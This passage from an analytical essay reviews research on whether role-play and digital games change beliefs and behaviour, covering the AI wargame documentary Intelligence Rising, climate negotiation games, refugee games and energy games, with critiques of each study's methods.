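A 2026 British documentary by Elena Andreicheva, also called *Intelligence Rising*, brings this kind of exercise to a much larger audience. The players include the retired generals Stanley McChrystal and Patrick Sanders, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom RAND lists among the donors for its own exercises.

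The film shares its title with the academic game, but the two have different credited designers. SXSW London's 2026 programme says that Marc Warner, chief executive and co-founder of the AI company Faculty, designed the wargame in the film. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace their game to the role-play that Cotton-Barratt, Page and Avin explored in 2017. It is unclear whether Warner borrowed from the academic game or only arrived at the same name, so what the facilitators learned from their 43 games can't be assumed to apply to the exercise in the film.

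In their fundraising appeal, *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, the film-makers ask for money to show the film to decision-makers and to run wargames in the United States and elsewhere. People would sleep better, they write, "knowing that every government had played a version of this game". They also plan to pair some screenings with short "wargame tasters" for the public. This is sensible, because a cinema audience only watches other people make the decisions.

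The appeal describes the film as a rehearsal, "not a warning about AI". In their 2026 programme, the organisers of the Transilvania International Film Festival instead promoted it as a documentary that "doesn't shy away from the most alarming scenarios".

Elena Rubashevska reviewed the film for the Spanish culture magazine El Hype after the CPH:DOX festival in Copenhagen. In *"Intelligence Rising": Impending AI Doom at CPH:DOX* (2026), she complains that its "overtly dystopian tone", with shimmering lights, robotic guidance and ominous music, leaves viewers little room to think about the arguments. Hers is only one review, so it is weak evidence of how audiences in general responded. But the complaint matters because the film's makers hope it will prepare governments, and music can make a decision feel momentous whether or not the situation is plausible. Orion's tearful voice has a similar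 effect in *We Need to Talk*.

Rubashevska also points out that the players knew the cameras were on them. A retired general who might privately consider a first strike has good reasons not to suggest one in a documentary. Participants in the *AI 2027* session that featured a worried Chinese government could speak more freely, because they played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not who said it. The film shows more of what happens in an exercise, but its players may have been less candid.

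The behaviour she describes was predictable. The Europeans expressed "deep concern" and did little, while the Americans proclaimed their belief in democracy and created profitable conditions for corporations. This could mean that the players understood these governments well or, equally, that they were playing caricatures, and a viewer can't tell which. She also found the line-up overwhelmingly Western and male. Schelling's argument suggests that the choice of players matters, since people with similar careers are likely to overlook similar things.

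The film-makers' word "rehearsal" is too strong for an exercise about AI. People who practise for an earthquake know roughly what an earthquake does, but no government knows what an AI catastrophe would look like. Ministers could therefore practise for the wrong one and become overconfident. They could still fix weaknesses that would matter in many different crises. For example, a minister who sets up a private line to Beijing after playing has gained something, even if the real emergency looks nothing like the game. Ministers would gain little if they remembered only the plot and expected the trouble to start with driverless cars in Los Angeles.

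## Climate negotiation games: World Climate and the tipping-point game

Of the games researchers have tested, climate negotiation games are the most similar to AI tabletop exercises. Players represent governments and negotiate face to face, and a model then calculates how their decisions would affect the world. Climate change, like the risk from advanced AI, threatens the whole world, does its worst damage in the future, and tempts each country to leave the sacrifices to others. Researchers have surveyed well over a thousand people before and after they played these games, but nobody has published measurements of what officials learn from playing through an AI crisis.

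Climate games differ from AI games mainly in how far anyone can trust the model. C-ROADS, the computer model behind the best-known climate game, closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850. The facilitator of an AI exercise has no such records to check a ruling against. If players of climate games still come away with odd beliefs about the risk despite this advantage, designers of AI games have more reason to worry.

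### A session of World Climate

In *World Climate*, players try to negotiate an agreement that keeps global warming well below 2 °C. The game's makers recommend two to three hours and 8 to 50 players (Climate Interactive, *World Climate Simulation*). *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) describes how a session runs.

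The players split into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation reads a two-page memo about its emissions, its negotiating goals and public opinion at home. The facilitator, playing a United Nations leader, gives a short talk on where the climate is heading. Each delegation then decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall, and by what percentage a year. It also decides how much effort to put into protecting and planting forests, and how much to contribute to a fund for poorer countries or request from it.

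After bargaining with the others, each delegation announces its pledge in a short speech. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, which shows in about a second how much the world would warm. In Rooney-Varga and colleagues' experience, the first pledges always fall short. They often resemble the real pledges under the Paris Agreement, which would lead to about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100.

Many players are surprised that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising even though they agreed to cut emissions. The facilitator explains this with a bathtub. Emissions are the water from the tap, and the forests and oceans that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. At the time of the study, about twice as much was flowing in as draining out. If the tap runs at 10 litres a minute and the drain takes 5, turning the tap down to 8 still adds 3 litres a minute, and the level stops rising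 only when the tap is down to 5.

The facilitator also shows maps of coastal cities at higher sea levels. The delegations then negotiate a second round, and a third if there is time, before a debriefing.

This is procedural rhetoric, but players have better grounds to believe it than in *Universal Paperclips* or the *Civilization* mod. A delegation that fails because it assumed that lower emissions would mean less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has misunderstood the real atmosphere as well as the game. Players can also change the assumptions in C-ROADS, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and see how the results change.

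### What changed among 2,042 players

Rooney-Varga and colleagues studied 39 sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017, with 2,042 participants ranging from schoolchildren to executives. They surveyed people shortly before and after playing, and 42% returned a usable pair of surveys. Each survey measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Average before | Average after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
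| Urgency (worry, fear, anger and similar feelings) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 SD |
| Knowledge of the impacts of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 SD |
| Understanding of how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 SD |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 SD |
| Knowledge that humans are the cause | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 SD |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 SD |

The most valuable change is in players' understanding of how carbon dioxide builds up, because that question has a right answer and earlier research had found that even highly educated adults get it wrong. The share of players who answered correctly rose from a third to a half, but the other half still got it wrong after a session that had demonstrated the answer. The rise in hope is also encouraging, since fear appeals have more influence when people believe that the recommended action works.

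These are before-and-after figures, with no comparison group. The slide presentation on climate change, the group discussion, or answering the same questions a second time might have produced part of the change even without a game. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that the opening survey could have primed people, and they suggest comparing the game with traditional teaching. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

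Research on games often relies on volunteers, which is a weakness. In this study, however, about 44% of the participants had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of participants who chose to come.

The game also worked on people who did not already favour government action. Among American players who opposed government regulation of the free market, the share who knew that humans cause climate change rose from 65% to 83%. The gap between them and supporters of regulation shrank from 21 percentage points to 9. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups after the game, but this doesn't mean the gap closed, partly because they set a very strict threshold for significance to allow for running 104 tests.

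They also checked for a ceiling effect by comparing the third of players with the lowest starting scores to the third with the highest. Urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 in the lowest third, a large effect of 0.86 SD, and barely changed in the highest third (0.88 to 0.87). They conclude that the game worked for people who began with little concern or knowledge.

Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern. People's answers vary a little from one survey to the next, so the lowest third includes some people who happened to answer low the first time and would probably score higher on any second survey. The reverse is true of the highest third. If every player really gained 0.05, and regression moved both extreme groups about 0.05 towards the middle, the lowest third would gain 0.10 and the highest third nothing, which is almost exactly what happened. If an AI game seems to work best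 on sceptics, its organisers should check for this effect by also surveying a comparison group of sceptics who don't play.

Players whose sense of urgency grew most also tended to report the largest increase in their intent to act, whereas gains in knowledge were not linked to intent. Rooney-Varga and colleagues infer that feelings motivate people more than information does. This may be true, but players who wanted to please the organisers would also have reported increases in both urgency and intent. If the inference is right, it is both useful and worrying for designers of AI games, because a game could mobilise people without informing them.

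### Later studies, including one without the role-play

A 2025 study followed 1,246 participants in a related game, the *Climate Action Simulation*, and found that gains in knowledge and engagement lasted six months. Players use a model called En-ROADS to test policies such as a carbon price, rather than national pledges. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), a summary by the game's makers, many participants later took real-world action they attributed to the simulation.

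A six-month follow-up is better evidence than a survey on the day, but participants' own explanations for what they did are less reliable. Someone who starts cycling to work after a climate game may sincerely credit the game for a decision that had several causes. Climate Interactive's executive director was also one of the researchers.

Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024), in *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, ran a randomised experiment on the En-ROADS simulator without any role-play. They analysed answers from 249 students at a German distance-learning university. Three groups spent eight minutes using the simulator, with different amounts of guidance, to find policies that would limit warming to 1.5 °C. A fourth group spent the same time studying two screenshots, one of the starting position and one of a solution.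 The screenshots make this group an informative control, which the *World Climate* study lacks.

Using the simulator changed people's opinions of particular policies. Compared with the screenshot group, users thought carbon pricing and new zero-carbon technology were more effective, and renewable energy subsidies and energy efficiency improvements were less effective. They were also more confident that such tools could help them judge climate policies. But they felt no more concerned or motivated to act, and the groups' average beliefs about climate impacts and the urgency of action were almost identical.

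The experiment could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, and its participants spent eight minutes alone at a screen rather than an afternoon bargaining. Still, adjusting the controls of a good model doesn't seem to be enough to make people feel that climate change is urgent. If *World Climate* does make people feel this, the cause may be the negotiation, the facilitator's talk or the extra time.

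Longer interactive teaching can change people's views. In a randomised trial of a three-hour climate workshop with 1,845 students at French universities, support for costly policies, such as a tax on beef and a ban on short-haul flights, was 7 percentage points higher among participants than in the control group. That workshop was not *World Climate*, and no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either *World Climate* or a lecture with the same slides. Any university that already runs the game could do this cheaply.

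Landmann and colleagues also noticed a possible side effect. Simulator users were more likely than the screenshot group to name carbon removal as the factor that would have the most influence by the end of the century. The researchers think this may be a false belief, since current technology removes little carbon dioxide and uses a lot of energy. They suspect that users were frustrated to see each policy lower the temperature only slightly, and so hoped something else would work. The belief isn't clearly false, because the question was about the whole century and technology may improve. But if the researchers' explanation is correct, people can learn things from a simulation that its designers never intended to teach.

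### The tipping-point game

A role-play about climate tipping points, published in 2022, provides clearer evidence of this problem. A tipping point is a threshold past which a little more warming causes a large and possibly irreversible change in part of the climate system. The game's designers had found that 61% of the climate negotiators they surveyed were unfamiliar with the concept, and they built the game mainly for people involved in the United Nations talks.

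Each player represents a country in negotiations that run from 2018 to 2043 in five-year rounds. In every round, players divide their budgets among cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, developing technology to remove carbon dioxide, and helping other countries pay. A computer model then calculates the temperature, the state of the economy and the chance of passing each tipping point. A roll of digital dice determines whether any of them tips. If one does, the countries it affects receive a card in every later round describing the damage and its cost to them.

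The game has five tipping points, and it treats the coral reefs as already past theirs. Arctic summer sea ice and the West Antarctic ice sheet each start with a less than 10% chance of tipping, which rises as the world warms. The northern (boreal) forests and the Indian monsoon start at zero because the world is not yet warm enough for them to tip.

After the negotiation, players form small groups and make up stories about people living with the consequences in 2118. They imagine a flooded town or a family in it, whereas in the negotiation they worked with budgets and probabilities.

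The designers ran workshops in 2018 and 2019, mostly alongside climate talks and scientific conferences. They struggled to recruit the diplomats they had designed the game for, who made up only 8% of the 84 players. Most of the others were scientists or worked for non-governmental organisations. Half of the players (42) completed surveys before and after playing.

Average concern about tipping points rose from 4.46 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance. A ceiling effect is a likely reason, because 58% of those surveyed had already chosen the top answer, "extremely concerned", before they played. The survey could therefore have missed an increase, but the ceiling effect isn't evidence that there was one.

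The designers nevertheless conclude from written comments and the debriefings that the game increased concern. Most players who spoke about their level of concern said they were more concerned, and many said "much more". Some said the stories had made them think about their children or home towns, and one wrote, "The concrete narratives force you to make it real." The designers also took such comments as a sign that tipping points now felt closer, although the surveys found no significant change in how much danger players saw to their own country or lives.

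The surveys are better evidence than the spoken comments of how the average player changed. Facilitators asked people in front of the group whether they were now more or less concerned, and anyone the game had not moved could stay silent. The designers recognise that the speakers may not have been typical and did not fully overlap with the survey respondents. The comments are more useful for suggesting which parts of the game might have an effect. Researchers could follow up by running the negotiation with and without the storytelling.

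### Players absorb the game's odds

The game changed what players believed about particular tipping points much more clearly than it changed their general concern:

| Tipping point | What happened in the game | What happened to players' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | Already past the tipping point at the start | The share who thought it "virtually certain" rose from 13% to 53% |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Tipped in three of eight workshops | Judged likelihood fell from 5.47 to 4.91 on a seven-point scale |
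| Northern forests | Never tipped | The effects seemed further off, moving from 1.55 to 1.87 on a three-point scale |

The designers wanted the change about coral reefs, and it agreed with the science as they presented it. Playing the game may not have caused it, since the facilitators had told everyone beforehand that scientists believed the reefs had already tipped.

The other two changes went against the designers' hopes. The designers suggest that players thought the sea ice was safer because it often survived the dice rolls, and that the northern forests came to seem less pressing because the game ended in 2043, before the world was warm enough for them to tip. Viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* also came to see abrupt climate change as more distant, but apparently because they disbelieved the film, whereas these players seem to have believed the game.

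A demand effect can't easily explain these results. The workshop's organisers obviously wanted people to take tipping points seriously, so players trying to please them would have given higher answers about the sea ice, not lower ones.

Players also saw the chance of each tipping point on a large screen, and for sea ice it started below 10%. People who had thought the sea ice was likely to tip may have lowered their estimates because of that number, regardless of the dice rolls. Comparing the workshops where the ice tipped with those where it survived would help to separate the effect of the dice from that of the displayed number, but 42 people are too few for a firm answer. They also answered ten questions about risk, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a change by chance, so the result should be repeated before anyone relies on it heavily.

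If the model is right that the northern forests will not tip before 2043, players who moved their estimate from "a few years" towards "a few decades" learned something true. But players seem to learn from whatever the game contains, including the luck of the dice and the year in which it happens to stop.

Zhou, Hendra and colleagues (2024), in *Eternagram*, report a related pattern in a text adventure. The player chats with an AI-driven character who has lost his memory, in a world ruined by climate disasters. Players' views on climate after the game tended to match how they perceived its world while playing. This is weaker evidence, because the correlation could also come from players bringing the same outlook to the game and the survey.

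The odds are much harder to defend in a game about AI. Suppose a designer makes up a 10% chance that an AI takes over in each of five rounds. Humans survive in 59% of games (0.9⁵), so some groups will leave relieved and others alarmed, although they all faced the same risk. The facilitator could correct for luck by showing players the results of a thousand simulated games, but that would fix the made-up 10% even more firmly in their minds.

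As in the race between four AI companies, players need to see how changing the invented risk affects the outcome. Humans survive 95% of games when the risk is 1% a round and 17% when it is 30%.

The result for the northern forests suggests that what a game leaves out also affects what players believe. If an exercise covers two years and the AI always tries to seize power suddenly, players may start to think a gradual loss of control over decades is less likely, even though nobody said so. A designer can reduce this danger by telling players which possibilities the game omits and explaining that the reason is lack of time.

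### Can a debriefing correct this?

Designers usually connect a game to reality through a debriefing, in which players discuss where the two differ. Both *World Climate* and *Intelligence Rising* end with one. This is sensible because a facilitator who hears a player conclude that "the ice is probably safe" can explain that the dice rolls were lucky.

There is little evidence that debriefings do this. The tipping-point workshops included a debriefing, but surveys after the workshops still showed the unintended changes. That doesn't prove that debriefings fail, because the facilitators mainly asked what people had learned, how they felt and whether they were more concerned. They may never have discussed the dice rolls, and a debriefing that doesn't mention the odds is unlikely to correct people's impressions of them.

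Rooney-Varga and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that leading the discussion well may not be crucial. Experienced facilitators produced larger gains in hope than people who had taught themselves from online materials, but the study found no such difference in knowledge, urgency or intent to act. All the facilitators used the same slides and instructions, so the materials may have made up for the self-taught facilitators' inexperience. The second survey came after the whole session, so it can't show what the debriefing added.

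In the climate game *ClimarisQ*, the player accepts or rejects policies while trying to keep ecology, money and popularity from reaching zero. Extreme weather strikes at random, but more often as carbon dioxide builds up. Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people who had played the game. Some said it helped them appreciate the trade-offs in climate policy, but most said it hadn't substantially changed their everyday lives. The game's designers recommend using it with a facilitator who encourages discussion. The survey can't support this recommendation because respondents weren't asked whether they had played alone or with a facilitator. Faranda and colleagues also mention positive feedback from dozens of facilitated sessions, but people can enjoy a discussion without correcting their beliefs.

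Testing a debriefing would take almost no extra work. Organisers could give the second survey to a random half of their groups just before the debriefing, and to the other half just after it. They would need to ask about specific beliefs, such as how likely the sea ice is to tip, as well as about concern. For an AI game, they could ask players which events followed from someone's decision, which from the dice and which from a rule the designer invented. If the players surveyed after the debriefing answered no better than those surveyed before it, the organisers would know that they had to change the debriefing.

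### What 132 publications on disaster games add

Researchers still know little about how well games about floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards work, according to a 2026 review by Heidenreich and colleagues of 132 publications from 2007 to 2025. More than half of the publications tested only whether people could use the game and liked it, and most described games that the researchers had designed themselves. Games about AI should be harder to evaluate, because experts know more about what natural hazards do and how people can protect themselves from them.

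Increased knowledge is the most consistent finding among the 42 publications that measured effects on players. Twelve reported that players knew more facts after a game than before it, and three others found a benefit when they compared players with a control group. But players often took the same test twice, and none of these studies checked how much people improve just from having seen the questions already. Heidenreich and colleagues say some of the methods come close to "pseudo-evaluation".

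Some results also depended on who played and what the game was compared with. In a study of a game about heat, only people who didn't regularly play computer games learned anything. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, people who played *Hazagora*, a game about volcanic risk, learned more than a control group, but so did people who visited a museum instead.

Heidenreich and colleagues found that none of the 132 publications came from a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data so that they can't quietly drop a disappointing result. The publications rarely reported that a game had failed or had no effect, so Heidenreich and colleagues assume that many unfavourable results were never published. They say they cannot advise educators, based on this evidence, whether to use a game instead of another method.

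## Darfur is Dying: the same story as game, text and video

An educator choosing between a game and a leaflet needs an experiment that presents the same material in both. Few studies of disaster games do this, but researchers have told one story about a refugee girl in Sudan as a game, a video, a plain text and a text with choices, and compared what people did afterwards.

The story comes from *Darfur is Dying*, a free online game about the conflict in western Sudan. MTV's university channel, mtvU, launched it in April 2006 with the Reebok Human Rights Foundation and the International Crisis Group. The Communication Initiative's *Darfur is Dying* says the three organizations wanted to increase awareness and activism among students, at a time when the conflict had displaced more than 2.5 million people. LABoral's *Darfur is Dying* (2006), an exhibition page, credits the game to Susana Ruiz,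 Ashley York and Huy Truong. By August 2006 more than 800,000 people had played it, according to Wang and Singhal.

The player has to keep a refugee camp going while militias threaten to attack it. To fetch water, the player picks a character, such as a little girl called Poni, and runs across open country to a well outside the camp while militiamen patrol in jeeps. If they catch the character, the trip is over. Most players in the experiments lost, so they learned through the rules that a refugee can't fetch water safely.

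### Playing, reading and watching

Peng, Lee and Heeter published two experiments with the game in 2010. The first compared playing it with reading a text that had the same information, and the second compared playing it with watching a recording of someone else playing. Players reported more role-taking (taking the character's perspective) than readers or watchers. They also said they were more willing to help people in Darfur by donating money, signing a petition, discussing the crisis with friends or forwarding a link.

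Comparing players with watchers is more informative than comparing them with readers. Watchers saw the same animation and heard the same footsteps and engines as players, and lacked only control of the game. Readers also lacked the pictures and sound, so any of these differences could explain why they were less moved.

Both experiments relied on what people said they would do, which left room for a demand effect. Giving up money is a better test.

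### What people gave

Sharon Steinemann and two colleagues at the University of Basel ran that test in 2015. *The Impact of Interactive Technology on Prosocial Behavior* (Steinemann, 2019) reprints the study in full. They recruited 234 people online and randomly gave each of them one of six versions of Poni's story. The versions used text, text with pictures, or animation, each with or without choices. The animation with choices was the game itself, and the animation without them was a recording of it. Each version took about five to seven minutes.

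Afterwards, participants learned that they would get an unexpected one-dollar bonus. They could keep it or give any part of it to the charity Save Darfur.

| Medium | Average share given without choices | Average share given with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 49% | 65% |
| Text with pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Animation | 51% | 67% |

Across the three media, people who had made choices gave 63% of the dollar and people who hadn't gave 51%, a difference of about 0.3 SD. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 4% of the time. The medium made no detectable difference. A plain text with choices raised almost as much as the full game, and anyone can write one in a few days with free software. Steinemann and colleagues point out that they had told people to finish, and that outside an experiment a game may attract more people than a text and keep them longer.

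The evidence for the game is weaker than the overall result suggests, because only 29 people played it. They gave 16 points more than the 40 who watched the recording, but with such small groups and such varied donations, that gap could easily be chance. The overall result depends on combining all three versions with choices.

The researchers also removed five people who had won the game, because nobody could win in the other versions. This was reasonable, but it took the most successful players out of only one group. If all five had kept their whole dollar, the overall advantage of having choices would have shrunk from 12 points to 9, small enough to be chance. Everyone left in the results had watched Poni get caught, so the experiment doesn't show how generous winners would have been. That matters for games with a happy ending, such as *The Choice Before Us*.

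Choices did not increase role-taking or stated willingness to help, both of which had risen in the 2010 experiments. Role-taking was highest among people who read the text with choices, perhaps because words convey a character's thoughts better than a cartoon does. The second team did find an effect on donations, which the first team had not measured. Both teams' results favour interaction, but neither team reproduced the other's.

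### Did people give more because the story meant more to them?

Interaction might raise donations directly, for instance because people who have been active for five minutes are more ready to do something else. It might also raise them indirectly, by making the story mean more to people. Steinemann and colleagues looked for this indirect effect by asking about appreciation, which is media psychologists' term for finding something moving, meaningful and thought-provoking. Appreciation is different from fun, and people can feel it without enjoying themselves, as when watching *Schindler's List*.

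People who made choices appreciated the story more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of appreciation went with a donation about 6.7 percentage points larger. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

0.49 × 6.69 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The total effect was 11.8 points, of which 8.5 did not run through appreciation. The researchers nevertheless say that appreciation "fully mediated" the effect, by which they mean that the 8.5 points were no longer statistically significant. That doesn't make them zero. By the researchers' figures, appreciation accounts for little more than a quarter of the advantage.

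Even that quarter is uncertain, because the researchers could randomly assign choices but not appreciation. Generous people may be more easily moved by a story about a refugee and would have given more anyway, so appreciation and giving could be linked even if neither caused the other. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their design.

Participants enjoyed the experience much more when they could make choices, but those who enjoyed it more did not give more. A designer who simplifies an AI game to make it more fun may therefore attract more players without making them more willing to act.

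### A larger test of choices

In *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change*, Steinemann, Iten and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why choices had worked before, but in this study they didn't work. The researchers published their plan before collecting data and ended up with 634 participants. The story, adapted from a magazine-style article, follows a single parent with three children who unexpectedly becomes homeless. Half the participants made eight decisions in the story, such as whether to open a letter at once or wait until the evening.

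To keep the content identical, the researchers saved the story each of these players had created and gave it to the next person in the other group to read. The 2015 experiment did not match content in this way.

Both groups gave about 30% of a one-dollar reward to a housing charity. The estimated direct effect of having choices was 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 3, so a 12-point advantage is very unlikely for this story. Participants who made choices felt more responsible for what happened to the family, which confirms that they noticed they were in control. But those who felt more responsible weren't clearly more generous.

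Each extra point of appreciation was associated with a donation about 7 percentage points larger, nearly the same as in 2015. Unlike in 2015, making choices did not increase appreciation. People who find a story moving seem to give more, whether or not they can influence it.

Participants who identified more with the parent tended to give less, the opposite of what most advocates of role-play would expect. Nearly a quarter of the participants had been through something similar themselves, and they identified more strongly but gave less, possibly because they still needed the money or doubted that a charity would help. Identifying with a character is therefore a poor sign that a person will act on the character's behalf.

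Steinemann, Iten and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing effect, and prefer the one that the choices were too trivial. If the letter is opened late, the family loses a day of packing, and every version ends with a friend offering them a place to stay. Poni's player, by contrast, can lose everything by turning the wrong way. Later in the thesis, Steinemann concludes that choices feel meaningful when they pose moral dilemmas with clear consequences, which supports this explanation.

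The text version of Poni's story doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because its choices hardly mattered either. Unless readers ran straight at a jeep, they got the same story whichever way they turned, and the militia always caught Poni on the eighth page. Yet these readers gave 65%. They didn't know that their choices made so little difference, so perhaps people only need to believe that a great deal is at stake.

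In *The Impact of Meaningful Game Narratives on Attitudes towards Racial Outgroups*, Shaza, Yu and colleagues directly tested the effect of giving players' choices consequences. Seventy people played a fantasy game in which the hero has to work with a disliked outsider. Half were warned that their choices could have severe consequences, and had to decide whether to save the outsider or their own town. This half found the story no more meaningful than the other half did, and their attitudes to people of other races improved no more. With 35 people in each group and only one extra decision, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but its results don't support consequences as the explanation.

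The other explanation is that choices do little and the 2015 result was luck. Suppose choices raise donations by 4 percentage points. In an experiment as small as the one in 2015, a difference would have to exceed 10 points to be statistically significant, which would happen only about one time in nine. When it did, the researchers would report an effect at least two and a half times too large. This is why Steinemann, Iten and colleagues warn that both earlier studies of *Darfur is Dying*, including Steinemann's own, had too few participants and may have exaggerated the benefit.

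The 4-point figure is roughly the average advantage across the studies, with the larger study given more weight. It assumes the stories are similar enough to combine, and its margin of error includes zero.

### Another refugee game, three more experiments

*Darfur is Dying* might be an unusually good or bad game. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game* (van ’t Riet, Meeuwes and colleagues, 2018) used a different one, *Against All Odds*, in which the player escapes from an unnamed country after a military coup. The secret police demand that the player sign declarations of support for the regime. Later, the player has two minutes to pack a bag and must decide on a mountain path whether to abandon an injured friend. Refusing to sign, packing too slowly and staying with the friend all lead to prison or death, after which the player repeats the level. These rules convey that refugees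 do not choose to leave and that acting decently can get them killed.

The researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, students (134 according to the paper's abstract, 131 according to its methods section) played the game, watched part of a television programme about refugees, read a newspaper interview with a Syrian father and daughter, or did none of these. The second, with 94 students, dropped the television programme and replaced the interview with a written account of the game's events. In the third, 161 secondary-school pupils played the game or watched an edited recording of it.

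Everyone then rated their willingness to help refugees from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Game | Text | Video | Neither game, text nor video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.13 | 5.19 | 5.35 | 4.94 |
| Second | 5.28 | 5.42 | not used | 5.53 |
| Third | 4.21 | not used | 4.82 | not used |

The game never produced the greatest willingness to help. In the second experiment, its players were slightly less willing to help than people who had seen nothing. The third experiment used different questions and asked them both before and after. Willingness fell from 4.60 to 4.21 among players and barely changed among those who watched the video (4.79 to 4.82). van ’t Riet and colleagues advise against concluding that the game backfired, since the first two experiments found no substantial difference between playing and doing nothing. A demand effect can't explain the game's weak results, because it would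 have raised the players' scores.

The experiments are too small to rule out a modest advantage for the game. In the second, the data are compatible with anything from the text beating the game by 0.7 SD to the game beating the text by 0.3 SD. But players spent about 15 minutes on the game, while reading either text took about two and a half, so even if the two were equally persuasive, the text would have had the same effect in a sixth of the time.

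The results on immersion are more damaging to the case for games. The researchers asked people whether they had felt drawn in and had really wanted to finish. In the first experiment, the interview and the television programme scored higher than the game. In the second, people who read a plain description of the same events scored 5.51 and players scored 4.00, a gap of about 1.2 SD. Transportation can favour games only if playing absorbs people more than reading does, which it did not do here.

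The only measure that favoured the game was bodily presence, the feeling of being inside the character. In the third experiment, players felt this more strongly, by 0.32 SD. They agreed more, for instance, that the character's movements felt like their own. But they thought the character was less like them than watchers did, by 0.41 SD. Bodily presence also didn't seem to make anyone more helpful. Players who reported more of it were more willing to help, but they had been more willing before they played, and the connection disappeared once the researchers accounted for that.

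van ’t Riet and colleagues suggest that the controls may have distracted players. Somebody working out which button to press has less attention left for the situation of refugees, and people who sit down to a game may expect fun, whereas people given a text expect to learn something. They also consider that they may have picked a poor game, perhaps one that did not make players feel competent. They admit that they thought of this afterwards, and that nothing about *Against All Odds* would have led an expert to predict its failure. If researchers can call a game bad only after it has failed, the claim that good games persuade can't be tested.

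The player's role may matter more than the amount of control. *Amplifying Player Experience to Facilitate Prosocial Outcomes in a Narrative-Based Serious Game* (Wei, Schmierbach and colleagues, 2025) studied a game about bullying in which people could play different roles. Control over the game produced the intended empathy only among those who played the bully. This is a single study and its other results were mixed, but it is more relevant to games about AI than refugee games are, because the player of *Universal Paperclips* also causes the harm instead of suffering it. A victim's choices may add little to a story that is already upsetting, whereas a player who chooses to hurt somebody has to account for that choice.

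### Twenty minutes of EnerCities against 37 slides

Refugee games are designed to evoke sympathy. Games about AI also have to explain how something works, so the energy game EnerCities is a useful comparison. Players build a city and must balance the economy against the environment. In an earlier study of 653 students in five European countries, those who had played the game were more aware of energy use and had more favourable attitudes to saving energy than those who had not.

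That study surveyed students only after the game, and the non-players had received no information. *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition* describes an experiment in which non-players read nearly the same information that players got. A week after a first survey, 23 students played for 20 minutes and another 23 read 37 slides that used the game's pictures, wording and trade-offs. Everyone then watched a four-minute comedy clip, to clear their short-term memory, and took the survey again.

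| Measure | Game | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in attitudes to saving energy at home (seven-point scale) | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Rise in attitudes to energy policy (seven-point scale) | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Rise in knowledge (out of 15 points) | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Credibility of the information (seven-point scale) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Both groups learned something. Chance could explain the differences in the first three rows, and a ceiling effect may have limited how much attitudes rose in both groups. The difference in credibility is large enough to take seriously. Students trusted the same facts less in the game than in the slides, and they found the game no more enjoyable.

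This distrust is a problem for anyone who wants to explain AI risk through a game, but it may also be healthy, because games mix facts with rules that exist only to keep the game going.

EnerCities is also the only one of these comparisons to show whether people ended up knowing more. Van ’t Riet and colleagues tested pupils' knowledge about refugees in their third experiment, but left the results out of the paper for brevity. The donation studies measured how much people gave, not how well they understood Darfur or homelessness.

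The EnerCities paper also reviews 60 persuasive games and shows that such comparisons are scarce. Forty-five of the games had no published results on whether they worked. Of the 15 with results, eight had a comparison group, and only one of those groups got similar information. The game in that study, about homelessness, did not significantly change players' attitudes or knowledge, though players became more sympathetic towards homeless people than readers did.

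### Why the pooled results look so much better

On its own, a summary of health games would give a far more optimistic picture. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes* (2026) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants, on subjects such as asthma, cancer and vaccination. Players scored 0.66 SD higher on knowledge and 0.50 SD higher on attitudes than the comparison groups.

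Many of the trials did not compare the game with any education, although the abstract presents these results as gains over traditional education. In the 16 trials behind the attitude figure, the comparison group got nothing in nine, its usual care in two, and some other kind of teaching in only five. The average therefore mostly measures whether a game is better than no game.

An invented example shows how such an average can coexist with the null results. Suppose that games beat nothing or usual care by 0.70 SD, and beat other teaching by a negligible 0.06 SD. A plain average over the 16 trials would be:

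(11 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.06) ÷ 16 = 0.50 SD

That is the published figure, even though in this example someone who already had a good leaflet would gain almost nothing by making a game. The real trials may not divide so neatly, and the published analysis doesn't report a separate average for each kind of comparison. The researchers could calculate these averages from data they already have.

They did rank types of game against types of teaching, and they report that three types of game changed attitudes more than traditional education did. This would count against the explanation above, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The reported advantages are 11 to 13 points, but the trials used questionnaires with very different scales, and average starting scores ranged from about 2 in one trial to 77 in another. A 13-point gain is impossible on some of these scales and modest on others. The estimates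 for these three types also seem to be indirect, because in the paper's list of attitude trials, only phone games were compared directly with classroom teaching.

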